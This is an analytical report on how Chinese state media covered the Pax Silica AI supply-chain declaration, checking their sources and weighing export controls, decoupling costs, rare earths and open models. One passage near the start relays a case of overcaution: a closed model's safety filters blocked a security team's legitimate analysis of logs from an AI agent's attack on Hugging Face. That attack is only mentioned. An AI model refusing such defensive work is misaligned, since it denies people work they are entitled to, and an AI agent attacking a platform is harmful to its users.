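WAICO may also have been an awkward example. A commentary against exclusive groups would have needed space to explain that WAICO is different because any sovereign state may join. There is no evidence that Zhang or the editors considered this. Hu had mentioned WAICO in August only to point out Kazakhstan's double membership, so the science ministry's newspaper may not regard the organisation as part of its subject.

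Zhang also leaves out China's open AI models, which weakens the argument more. People's Daily had used them to make its case in a commentary ten days before Hu's column. *开放共赢是人工智能发展的必由之路* (2026), roughly "Openness and shared benefit are the only way forward for AI", discussed a letter in which an association of nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups opposed American restrictions on Chinese open models.

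People's Daily argued that small companies cannot afford to train large models or pay for the leading closed ones. It cited an unnamed industry monitor as saying that Chinese models regularly accounted for more than 30% of the text that American companies processed with AI, with a peak of 46%. These shares are so high that they may describe only one platform, not the whole market.

The same writer described an attack by an AI agent on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. The security team first tried a leading closed American model, but its safety filters blocked the analysis of the attack logs. A Chinese open-source model then helped the team reconstruct the attack within hours. The case may not be typical, but it is a specific example of a foreign user benefiting from Chinese openness.

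People's Daily ended with a sentence very close to Zhang's headline, saying that bans that go against the tide cannot block the trend towards open cooperation. Zhang's November commentary repeats the slogan but mentions no Chinese model, company or foreign customer. The August piece is more persuasive for readers outside China, who have heard the slogan before.

### What readers were not told

None of the three commentaries names any of the nine governments that signed with the United States, though their names were easy to find in Chinese. On the evening of 16 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik listed all nine in *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), which also described the infrastructure they wanted to protect and mentioned the planned working groups.

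Without the list of signatories, the pact looks like an American project with unnamed partners. Readers can more easily see ten governments as a small circle if they don't know that the ten include India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories also include a country from each region in Zhang's example of a typical AI system. The United States could provide the algorithmic frameworks, Japan and South Korea the manufacturing, Britain the European ideas about governance, and India a very large emerging market. The example therefore does not by itself show that the signatories need China.

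Diplomacy might explain the silence. Five of the signatories had taken part in the APEC meetings that Xi hosted the week before, and Beijing wants to keep several of the others as customers and investors. Blaming only Washington offends fewer people. In August, though, Hu named Kazakhstan and Chile as countries under American pressure. Naming governments that had chosen to sign would have helped the argument less.

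Zhang also omits the five working groups, which, according to Times of Oman, are meant to give the participants a mechanism for coordinating policy. Elcano's January remark about principles with no implementation mechanism therefore needed an update by November, even if only to say that the ten had proposed one. Zhang could have mentioned the groups and remained sceptical, since Bureaucracy Times found that the declaration still left open how the governments would carry out their commitments.

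The commentaries also leave out the reasons the signatories gave. Zhang refers to "security" without saying whether the ten governments fear technology theft, disruption of ports and networks, or a supplier using its position to pressure them. None of the three mentions dependence on Chinese rare earths or China's export licences for them.

Some of the omitted facts would have strengthened Zhang's argument, and critics in Europe and Washington had more specific complaints about the coalition than the Chinese newspaper did. EU governments had objected to the declaration's vague definitions, and Guancha had reported this in Chinese on 16 November. The declaration also imposed no joint export controls, and their absence would have been better evidence of weakness than a January analysis of a different document. Funding was uncertain too. Bureaucracy Times notes that the Senate Appropriations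 Committee, in its explanatory statement for the 2027 budget, had asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, and that this request is not the same as a reporting requirement enacted by Congress.

### Reprints and replies

As of early December, there is no known reprint of any of the three texts in Chinese or English. There is also no known reply from the State Department, any other signatory, or the foreign publications and institutes that Zhang cited. Posts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and publishing app, are hard to trace from outside, and the video may have circulated there without the text.

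Chinese news sites copy one another freely, so the absence of reprints is more significant. People's Daily Online republished the Global Times commentary in August, and the Beijing portal Qianlong carried the People's Daily piece on open models. Yicai, Jiemian and other sites copied Mao's three sentences of 16 November from the state broadcaster within hours. Editors elsewhere were evidently willing to publish the Foreign Ministry's position on the pact but had little interest in the science newspaper's longer version of it.

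The lack of an American reply is less informative. Officials seldom answer a reporter's column in a ministry newspaper, and Zhang's contained no threats or specific requests. Its title said the declaration could not stop AI cooperation, and nobody in the ten governments seems to have felt a need to dispute this.

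## Do the cited sources say what the commentaries claim?

The two long commentaries cite five foreign sources. There is enough evidence to judge three of them, and Zhang Mengran reported the main point of each fairly. But Zhang left out findings from the Elcano Royal Institute and the Associated Press (AP) that weaken the argument. The English version also attributes a quotation to Elcano that does not appear in the English text of its analysis. The other two sources are not judged here because the Shattered article does not turn up in web searches and the CSIS citation has not been checked.

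| Source | Subject | Claim in the commentaries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, November 2026 | The signing in San Francisco | The pact is meant to protect AI supply chains from China | Accurate in substance; exact words unconfirmed |
| Elcano, January 2026 (Chinese version) | The founding declaration of Pax Silica | It is a non-binding political signal, not a set of new policies | Accurate but selective |
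| Elcano, January 2026 (English version) | The same | It sets out principles and has no implementation mechanism yet | Quotation unconfirmed; out of date for the November text |
| AP, June 2026 | Nvidia and its Chinese rivals | Export controls helped Chinese chipmakers and weakened Nvidia in China | Accurate but selective |
| Shattered, November 2026 | Buying only from allies | It raises costs | None |
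| CSIS, September 2026 | Middle powers and AI governance | Many take part in several arrangements and do not choose sides | None |

### Who the pact is aimed at

The Financial Times reported on the signing on 15 November, with comments from Jacob Helberg. The article is behind a paywall, but other outlets relayed it. The next morning, iNews24's Korean report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026) cited the newspaper's report that the United States had made the agreement with its allies to respond to China's influence in AI. Open Magazine and Guancha gave similar accounts, so Zhang got the substance right.

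The Financial Times's exact wording is less certain. The English commentary quotes it as "protect AI supply chains from China", while the Chinese version translates literally as "from China's influence". The difference probably comes from translation, because Chinese usually includes the word for "influence" when describing protection from a danger. Korean-language and Chinese-language accounts are not enough to establish what the newspaper printed in English.

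Zhang introduces the quotation with *zhiyan* ("said bluntly"), which makes an ordinary description sound like an admission. The description comes from the Financial Times, not from a signatory, so it is evidence of how informed journalists understood the pact.

Zhang took the newspaper's description of the pact but left out its explanation, which was dependence on Chinese supplies such as rare earths.

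### A political signal with policies behind it

Zhang's Chinese paraphrase closely matches the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a policy analysis written largely with Europe in mind. The English page gives no author or date, but the text fits Zhang's date of January 2026 because it describes the December 2025 signing and treats India, which joined in February 2026, as excluded.

The analysis is an essay, with market figures but no survey or model of its own. It interprets Pax Silica as four messages from Washington:

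- The United States will concentrate on the most advanced chips.
- It will sell older technology widely but reserve the frontier for allies.
- Countries with minerals but little industry will need finance on American terms.
- Washington prefers to deal with European governments one at a time.

The Elcano author calls Pax Silica "a non-binding declaration of intent" and concludes that it is mainly a political message, not a new set of policies. Zhang reports this almost exactly and tells readers that the assessment concerned the original declaration.

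The Elcano paper partly supports Zhang's view that such a signal is feeble. It says that Pax Silica neither creates nor dismantles any instruments, and that instruments are what matter in semiconductor diplomacy. But the declaration contained no new policies because the United States already had policies in place. The paper lists export controls, investment bans, subsidies and mining agreements, and describes Pax Silica as a grand way of presenting work already under way.

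Some of that work had changed what China could buy. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, American pressure had forced ASML to stop selling advanced lithography equipment to China. South Korean companies had restricted their sales of memory chips and the modernisation of their Chinese factories. Zhang told readers only about the declaration, which could be weak even though the policies around it were strong.

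The analysis also conflicts with Zhang's claim that the coalition wants to force China out of supply chains. In January, Elcano's author thought Washington no longer considered it essential to slow its competitors, and would rather sell them older chips and use the money to develop better ones. The author cited the American decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that newer models had already overtaken.

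On this account, the aim was to keep China permanently behind. The author estimated that the American lead had shrunk from four or five years at the start of the Biden administration to between six and 18 months. China has good reason to object to a policy of keeping it permanently behind, but that is a different complaint from being excluded.

Elcano also gives figures for the dependence that Zhang does not mention. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90%. The author writes that China's 2023 export controls on gallium and germanium showed that this position could be used for economic pressure. Helberg makes much the same argument for Pax Silica.

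Other passages would have helped Zhang. The author distinguishes *allies*, which share technology, finance and security with the United States, from *clients*, which can buy chips and AI services under rules that Washington sets. Allies get priority if supplies run short. This is a more precise version of the "small circle" charge than anything in the commentary.

The author also expected some dependence on Chinese inputs and know-how to last at least a decade, and thought China would probably dominate important parts of the chip industry within a few years. Zhang could have cited both forecasts as evidence that excluding China would be difficult.

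Non-Chinese writers have also used the term "silicon curtain", which appeared in Huanqiu's February headline. The Elcano paper takes it from Emilio García, who writes the newsletter *Chips y Poder* ("Chips and Power").

The bigger problem with the citation is its age. The Elcano paper attributed the absence of India and several Southeast Asian countries to their lack of frontier capabilities. India and the Philippines joined within months, and Pax Silica soon became much broader than the group of frontier countries the paper had described.

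The analysis was not entirely reliable about the original members either, as it included the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The *Pax Silica Timeline* from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, lists neither among the seven original signatories, though sources disagree about the Emirates. These details do not affect the judgement that the declaration was non-binding, but they are another reason not to rely heavily on such an early account.

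### The missing mechanism

Science and Technology Daily's English version quotes a sentence about principles without an implementation mechanism, but that sentence does not appear in the English text of the Elcano analysis. It may come from the Spanish version or from another Elcano publication, and there is no evidence that anyone invented it.

The analysis contains several sentences that match Zhang's paraphrase, including the one about a non-binding declaration of intent. An English editor who only wanted an exact quotation could have used one of these. The English version quotes a different sentence, which suggests that the editor was using a different Elcano text. If so, the two versions of the commentary may cite two sources under one name.

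The judgement itself was fair for the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, whose opening sentences assign no tasks. The Elcano Royal Institute's English analysis reaches a similar conclusion in different words, finding no new instruments.

The remark was becoming dated before the San Francisco meeting. ITIF reported in August that participating countries were developing agreements, investment initiatives and mechanisms for supply chain cooperation. The remark also does not accurately describe the November declaration, because the ten governments proposed five working groups.

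Officials can use a working group to compare national rules, exchange information and draft common positions, but it cannot normally require a government to change its export controls. It needs staff, a timetable and a way to check whether members do what they promised.

As of 24 November, the ten had proposed a mechanism but had not yet shown that it worked, so the English quotation was out of date.

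### Nvidia, Huawei and Beijing's part

AP published its story from Hong Kong on 29 June. The trade site ChinaTechNews reprinted it as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), crediting American export controls with boosting local chipmakers in the full headline. ABC News ran it as *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), without mentioning the controls in the headline.

It is a news feature with interviews and analysts' estimates. Zhang calls it a *diaocha* (an investigation or survey), which makes it sound more systematic than it was. The English version more accurately calls it a "report".

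Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told AP that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out, and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the AP story, *Huawei витісняє Nvidia з китайського ринку чипів для ШІ* (2026), includes estimates from the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia and Huawei each had roughly 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Bernstein thought Nvidia's share might fall to about 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to about 50%.

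These figures support Zhang's claim, though the size of the fall is uncertain. Huang sells chips, so he has an interest in showing that the controls were costly. Bernstein's 8% also looks too low compared with a later estimate from the market researcher IDC. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) reported that IDC put Nvidia's share of the data-centre market at 34% in the first half of the year. If the market were the same size in the second half and Nvidia sold nothing, its share for the full year would still be about 17%. The two firms may be measuring the market differently, but both found that Nvidia was losing market share.

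The AP story also describes Beijing's part in Nvidia's decline, which Zhang leaves out. American controls at first held up sales of the H200. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* reports that by the time Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had switched to encouraging companies to use Chinese-designed chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary the Washington think tank published 12 days earlier, went further, saying that American regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies but Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy the chips.

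This is awkward for Zhang's commentary, which cites AP directly after promising that China will not shut its doors just because others build walls. In the case Zhang chose, Washington had partly eased its restrictions on chip sales, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that Washington might tighten the restrictions again, so companies should not depend on American chips. Pax Silica governments use the same argument to justify reducing their dependence on Chinese minerals.

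Zhang's evidence is also incomplete on how independent China has become. According to InternetUA's summary of AP, China's most advanced models, including DeepSeek's, still relied heavily on Nvidia chips for training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Smuggling cases showed that demand for the American chips remained high. Nvidia can lose most of its market share in China while the country's best engineers still want its chips.

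Other details in the summary support Zhang's description of Chinese resilience. Some specifications of Huawei's Ascend 950 series had come close to those of the H200, and Huawei was linking thousands of its processors in clusters to train models. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei chips after early difficulties. The AP story describes China as catching up quickly but not yet having replaced American technology at the top end.

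Nvidia's loss in China is also weak evidence that the company was in trouble. InternetUA noted that Nvidia expected revenue of about $91 billion for May to July 2026 without counting on China. Zhang's wording is consistent with this, since both versions refer only to Nvidia's position in the Chinese market.

In the Chinese version, a reader could mistake Zhang's conclusion for AP's. Zhang reports AP's findings and then, after a dash in the same sentence, adds that attempts to contain China underestimate its capacity for innovation and misjudge the logic of the global division of labour. The English editors put this claim in a separate sentence beginning "Attempts to contain China thus", which presents it more clearly as the commentary's own inference.

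AP reported evidence that the controls had encouraged Chinese competitors, but this does not show that the controls failed. The United States introduced them for security reasons, and Huang himself put national security first when he spoke to AP. Judging the policy would require estimating how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the controls, which cannot be determined from market shares alone.

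### Costs and countries that don't choose

Neither commentary gives the title or writer of the Shattered article. Its reported point about the cost of buying only from allies is plausible, because a buyer with fewer suppliers often pays more. But neither commentary indicates whether the article compares prices or only contains a journalist's general remark, which would be much weaker evidence.

The article could also be about a policy the ten governments have not adopted. A government could reduce excessive dependence by adding a second supplier while still buying from China. This would cost something, but probably less than a complete ban.

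CSIS's September report on middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, matters more to the argument. According to the Chinese version of the commentary, many of these countries take part in various arrangements without picking a side in the contest over AI *governance*. The English version refers to the debate over AI *regulation*, a narrower subject, and uses the livelier phrase "joining everything". CSIS's wording would show which version is closer, and the report's count of countries and forums would show what "many" means.

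Even if Zhang reported the finding correctly, it would be only a limited argument against Pax Silica. A country can attend several forums on AI rules while trusting only a few partners with its chip designs or port systems. "Joining everything" would also include joining Pax Silica, so the habit could help explain why nine governments signed with the United States.

The pattern was much less visible for Pax Silica and WAICO themselves, since Bitabar found only Kazakhstan in both. This doesn't necessarily contradict CSIS, which may have looked at many other forums.

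Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) pointed out that the State Department's August draft letter against double membership was intended for Japan, Australia and South Korea, among others. All three signed the San Francisco Declaration three months later, and none is known to have joined WAICO. But they were already founding members of Pax Silica and close American allies, so their signatures do not show that the letter influenced them.

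## Can the pact stop AI cooperation, and what would exclusion cost?

The San Francisco Declaration cannot stop AI cooperation by itself, because it restricts nothing. American export controls can stop part of it, and the US government announced a strict new one on the day of the signing. Zhang Mengran is right that cutting China out completely would be very expensive, but adding suppliers outside China would cost much less. China's rare-earth controls of 2025 showed that depending on one country is expensive too.

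### Is the pact a blockade?

The ten governments did not agree on a common list of controlled goods in the declaration, so "blockading", the charge in Science and Technology Daily's short English text, does not describe it. Guancha's report on 凤凰网 concluded that any concrete policy would depend on what the participants did next. Bean notes that critics have faulted Pax Silica for being non-binding and unfocused, which also suggests that it is not a blockade.

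The charge fits American export controls better. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, announced a rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The first of the commentaries appeared five days later, and none of them mentions the rule.

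American companies already needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. In May the bureau confirmed that this applied to firms headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to the lawyer Scott Wise. But a Chinese firm could still rent computing time on the same chips from a data centre in another country.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close that gap. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such computing power have 90 days to get one.

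The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the limit. The largest AI data centres hold tens of thousands of chips or more. Splitting the work between connected sites doesn't avoid the limit, because the bureau counts linked data centres together.

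The rule also includes a licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries, a requirement Guo Jiakun denounced on 17 November. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Singapore therefore signed the declaration on the same day Washington announced new restrictions on the country.

Singapore may be on the list for a specific reason. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of 17 November, an AFP reporter mentions an American investigation into MegaSpeed, a Singapore firm that may have helped Chinese companies obtain Nvidia's most powerful technology. Even so, European governments had worried that Washington would sort its partners into categories, and it did this to Singapore although Singapore had signed the declaration.

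At the same briefing, the Phoenix TV reporter who asked Guo Jiakun about the rule mistakenly dated it to 16 October. Guo's angry answer came two days after the announcement, not a month, which fits the view that the ministry reacts most strongly to measures that directly hurt Chinese companies.

A Chinese critic could reasonably see the declaration and the rule as parts of one policy. The bureau says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports or lowering their status in the export control system. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their national policies, and Times of Oman quotes them as saying that each participant's security "is strengthened by the vigilance of all". If Japan and South Korea adopted similar rules, Chinese companies could lose access to computing power in several countries at once.

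But there is no evidence that the other nine governments agreed to copy the American rule. The bureau's press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and doesn't mention the State Department, which runs Pax Silica. The shared date could be a coincidence.

The American controls also leave room for a good deal of trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications for the data centre licences case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had relaxed the policy on the H200 in January, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. "Blockade" is therefore an exaggeration even for American policy, though not a wild one for the most advanced chips.

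### What would it cost to split the supply chain?

Zhang gives no figures for the cost of excluding China. Economists have produced many such figures, but most measure something much larger than Pax Silica.

The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that fragmentation now costs $213 billion to $307 billion a year and adds 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to world inflation. According to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, losses reach $6.9 trillion, or 6.4% of world GDP, in the report's escalation scenario. The present cost is between 0.2% and 0.3% of world GDP.

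These numbers support Zhang's general point, but they don't measure the cost of excluding China specifically. The Forum found that fragmentation had spread to disputes among traditional allies, including the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea, so part of the cost comes from disputes that don't involve China.

An estimate by the consultancy EY is closer to Zhang's scenario. EY warned that ending American reliance on China across the whole economy would cost the United States nearly $14 trillion, according to *Trump has tried to decouple from China* (Rogelberg, 2026). But the signatories agreed only to reduce *excessive* dependence in the AI supply chain.

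#### Winners and losers

*Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026), a working paper from France's central bank, models trade among many countries and sectors whose firms buy parts from one another. In the model, decoupling reduced both world trade and world welfare (how well off people are). The losses were larger when decoupling came through higher trade costs than through tariffs.

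A tariff at least brings in money that a government can spend, whereas licences, origin checks and searches for approved suppliers take time and money without raising revenue. Most of what the Pax Silica signatories might do to protect sensitive technologies would be of the second, more wasteful kind.

Neutral countries typically gained in the model, presumably because they could trade with both sides, and this gave bloc members a reason to leave. That is the best theoretical support for Zhang's claim that such groups cannot last. However, when Serfaty and Stumpner made the neutral countries choose a bloc, the Western one had a natural advantage. A forced choice of the kind in the State Department's August draft letter might therefore favour Washington, at least in this model.

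The World Economic Forum found almost the opposite for neutral countries. In its extreme scenario, countries outside the main blocs lose 10.7%, much more than the world average. The Forum counts financial as well as trade fragmentation, which may explain part of the difference. A poorer country can redirect its exports more easily than it can replace foreign lenders. A government such as Kazakhstan's cannot safely assume that it will benefit from staying neutral.

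The most relevant estimate of lost markets comes from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), which modelled the effect of export controls on American chipmakers' revenue, research spending and jobs. In the most severe of its four scenarios, a complete ban on sales to China, the companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, according to a summary in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. Competitors in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and China would take about $59 billion of those sales.

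So roughly three-quarters of the lost sales would go to other companies. This matches Zhang's prediction for American companies. The effect on the coalition is mixed, because South Korea is a signatory and its chipmakers would gain. The shift in sales also helps explain why Washington wants its allies to coordinate, since American controls achieve less if foreign firms sell China similar chips.

American companies cannot easily switch to domestic suppliers either. The United States makes only 12% of the world's chips, according to an ITIF (2026) article on proposed chip tariffs, and memory chip prices rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Giving up a supplier during this shortage would be expensive.

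### A worked example: chips from Arizona

The broad estimates depend on many assumptions, so a single product is easier to check. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has been producing them in Arizona since late 2024. Although this is a move out of Taiwan rather than China, it shows what buyers might pay when security influences where a factory goes.

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that building a plant in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The difference in production costs is much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* reports that the analysis firm TechInsights calculated that processing a wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, costs less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan.

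Both could be right, because equipment makes up most of a wafer's cost. TechInsights puts its share at well over two-thirds, and an ASML machine costs about the same wherever TSMC installs it. If two-thirds of the cost stays the same and the rest rises by 30%, the wafer costs 10% more.

Other analysts disagree, sometimes widely. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* collects estimates from AMD's chief executive Lisa Su, the bank Macquarie and the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table applies each estimate to SemiAnalysis's figure of $6,681 for a Taiwanese wafer, on the assumption that 60 large AI chips fit on a wafer.

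| Who made the estimate | Extra cost in Arizona | Cost of one wafer | Extra cost per AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Under 10% | Under $7,350 | Up to $11 |
| Lisa Su, AMD | 5–20% | $7,015–$8,017 | $6–$22 |
| Macquarie | Up to 30% | Up to $8,685 | Up to $33 |
| SemiAnalysis | 141% | $16,123 | $157 |

The lower estimates mostly count running costs, while the higher ones include the cost of building the plant. Even the highest adds only about $157 to a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, or about $315 if half the chips on the wafer are faulty. So where an AI chip is made hardly affects its price. Location matters more for cheap chips, because the manufacturer has less profit to cover the difference.

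TSMC's accounts are consistent with this. The company expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. According to TrendForce, TSMC still recorded about NT$14.6 billion in investment income from its American plant in the second quarter of 2026. Strong demand and government support help TSMC, so a less profitable manufacturer might find it harder to expand overseas.

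This goes against Zhang's claim, but only for one expensive product. An AI data centre also needs transformers, cooling systems, circuit boards and refined minerals, and replacing every Chinese supplier of these at once would cost far more than moving a single production step.

### What dependence costs

Zhang discusses the cost of leaving Chinese suppliers but not the cost of staying with them. Rare earths are the obvious test case. These 17 metals include some used in the strong permanent magnets in electric motors and electronics.

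China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines over 90% and makes almost 95% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Two decades ago it made only about half of the magnets.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. The disruption was serious but short, as shipments later recovered.

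That October, China announced much wider controls. Full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The agency estimates that the United States and Europe could each lose more than $1.5 trillion directly. The $6.5 trillion is the value of everything that depends on the materials, not a forecast of the loss, because companies have stocks and some could find substitutes.

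The IEA estimates that building more varied supply chains would cost about $60 billion over ten years, or $6 billion a year, according to the Azerbaijani news agency APA. If full enforcement cost foreign buyers a tenth of the $6.5 trillion, or $650 billion, in a single year, and new suppliers would prevent that loss, the investment would be worthwhile with about a 1% chance of full enforcement each year.

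After what happened in 2025, 1% seems a low threshold. On these figures, partial diversification is worth the money, and Helberg's argument about dependence is stronger than the Chinese commentaries acknowledge. But the coalition has barely begun to pay for it. The State Department said it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund, about 0.4% of the IEA's $60 billion, and the fund is meant to cover manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains as well as minerals. Bureaucracy Times notes that the department also hopes to attract money from private investors and sovereign wealth funds.

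The signatories depend heavily on Taiwan for chips, as well as on China. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates of how much a war over Taiwan would reduce GDP in its first year: 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan, 11% in China, 8% in India, 6.6% in the United States and 6.1% in the United Kingdom. These figures include losses from blocked shipping and falling markets as well as missing chips, so more factories in Arizona would prevent only part of the damage. They are a reason to spread production across more places, whatever one thinks of China as a trading partner.

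### Do restrictions make China stronger?

The AP report on Huawei's gains partly supports Zhang's claim that American controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. In ITIF's model, Chinese firms also gain some of the sales that American companies lose.

State media present this as a success of national policy. Chen and Gu describe Zhangjiang Science City in Shanghai, where hundreds of companies design, make, package and test chips. They say it accounts for about a fifth of the national industry. They quote Zhang Jianzhong, the founder of the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads, who wants AI to rest on "independence and controllability". The industry is large by these figures, but they are little evidence of how good its chips are.

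The American November rule on remote access suggests that Chinese chips have not yet replaced Nvidia's. Washington would have had little reason to regulate such access if Chinese companies were neither renting American computing power abroad nor expected to. A developer with enough good chips at home would also have less reason to pay a foreign data centre, although some may rent there to be close to foreign customers. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but this takes more electricity and engineering.

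The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Foreign factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless proven otherwise. The bureau now accepts fewer ways of proving this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Some designers will probably have to turn to Chinese factories. In the short run they may get worse chips, while the factories get orders and experience.

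Restrictions can therefore slow China now and strengthen it later. Whether they are worthwhile depends largely on which effect matters more. An American official who expects AI to change the military balance within a few years would accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for a lead today. Someone who expects slower change would worry more about creating a permanent competitor. Zhang doesn't discuss timing, and it can't be inferred from market shares.

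The same reasoning applies to China's rare-earth controls. If restrictions lead countries to build their own industries, Japan, India and the United States will build refineries and magnet factories, and China will eventually lose customers. Building this capacity will take time. In the IEA's projections for 2035, planned refining capacity reaches only about two-thirds of expected mine output, and planned magnet production only a third.

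### What crosses borders anyway

Zhang's claim that AI cooperation will continue despite the pact is most convincing for software, which García-Herrero expects to keep crossing borders. According to Caixin's summary of her essay, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. To stop people from using DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, a government would have to police every developer and company in the country.

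Singapore, a signatory, has built Chinese AI into a national project. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, Sea-Lion, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google. American companies also use Chinese models heavily, if the figures People's Daily cited in August are right.

Downloading a model is a limited form of cooperation, though, because it requires neither contact nor trust. A programmer in Tokyo can run Qwen without speaking to anyone at Alibaba, and can keep running it if relations between Japan and China collapse. The declaration doesn't prevent this, but governments can more easily interrupt cooperation that depends on continuing contact, such as a joint laboratory or a shared data centre.

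The pact could eventually affect joint research, because the signatories' definition of sensitive technologies includes knowledge as well as goods and software. A university that works with a Chinese partner on chipmaking equipment might face more questions from its government. The effect will depend on how broadly each of the ten governments reads the definition.

#### The dispute over distillation

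Knowledge can also spread against its owners' wishes, for example through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. American officials accused Chinese companies of this in September, and Mao Ning told Washington not to smear China.

In the same summary, García-Herrero argues that distillation leaves almost no trace, which makes it difficult to police. American companies may struggle to prove that a particular Chinese model learned from theirs, and an honest Chinese company may struggle to prove that its model did not. Cutting off access to the strongest American models does not completely stop distillation, because their abilities can still spread through open models that others have already trained.

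The best Chinese defence is that distillation is an ordinary technique and that developers everywhere learn from one another's work. Americans can best reply that a customer who accepts terms forbidding distillation and then does it anyway has broken an agreement, and it would be odd to call that cooperation.

The accusation also complicates Zhang's argument. If it is true, American restrictions have gaps, as Zhang would expect. But some of China's progress would then depend on continued access to American models, making that progress weaker evidence of Chinese resilience. The public evidence does not show how much of it depends on that access.

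### China's own restrictions

Science and Technology Daily's longer English text says China has "consistently championed openness". On the day it appeared, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would continue to suspend part of an export ban on the United States. The new suspension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026). The ban covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, and very hard materials for cutting and grinding.

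On 9 November, the ministry had similarly extended the suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls, a day before it was due to end. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) explains that this preserved part of the trade deal between Xi and Trump. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) sets out which controls are suspended and which still apply.

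| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium for magnets | In force |
| Controls of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
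| Ban of 2024 on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban of 2024 on sales to US military users | All dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

China also tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, according to the IEA. Japan had signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica a month earlier, but the two governments were quarrelling over other matters too, so the timing doesn't show that Beijing was punishing Japan for joining.

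A suspended control still affects buyers. A factory in Osaka or Michigan has to plan in case the suspension ends in January, and a two-month extension is too short to justify cancelling a contract with a second supplier. The October rules would also apply to goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift compares this with American practice on semiconductors, which Guo Jiakun had condemned as long-arm jurisdiction a week before the commentaries came out.

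China has a fair answer to some of this. It introduced its broadest export controls after years of American restrictions on chips, and it has kept most of the newest ones suspended. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), trade researcher Zhou Mi called the latest extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Chinese officials could add that requiring licences is not the same as banning exports, and that shipments recovered in 2025.

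But China is selective about what it shares. It is open with things that anyone can copy, such as model weights, and keeps control of things that give it leverage, such as refined minerals. It has also encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to license an American one. The United States is similarly selective, selling access to its best models while restricting the best chips.

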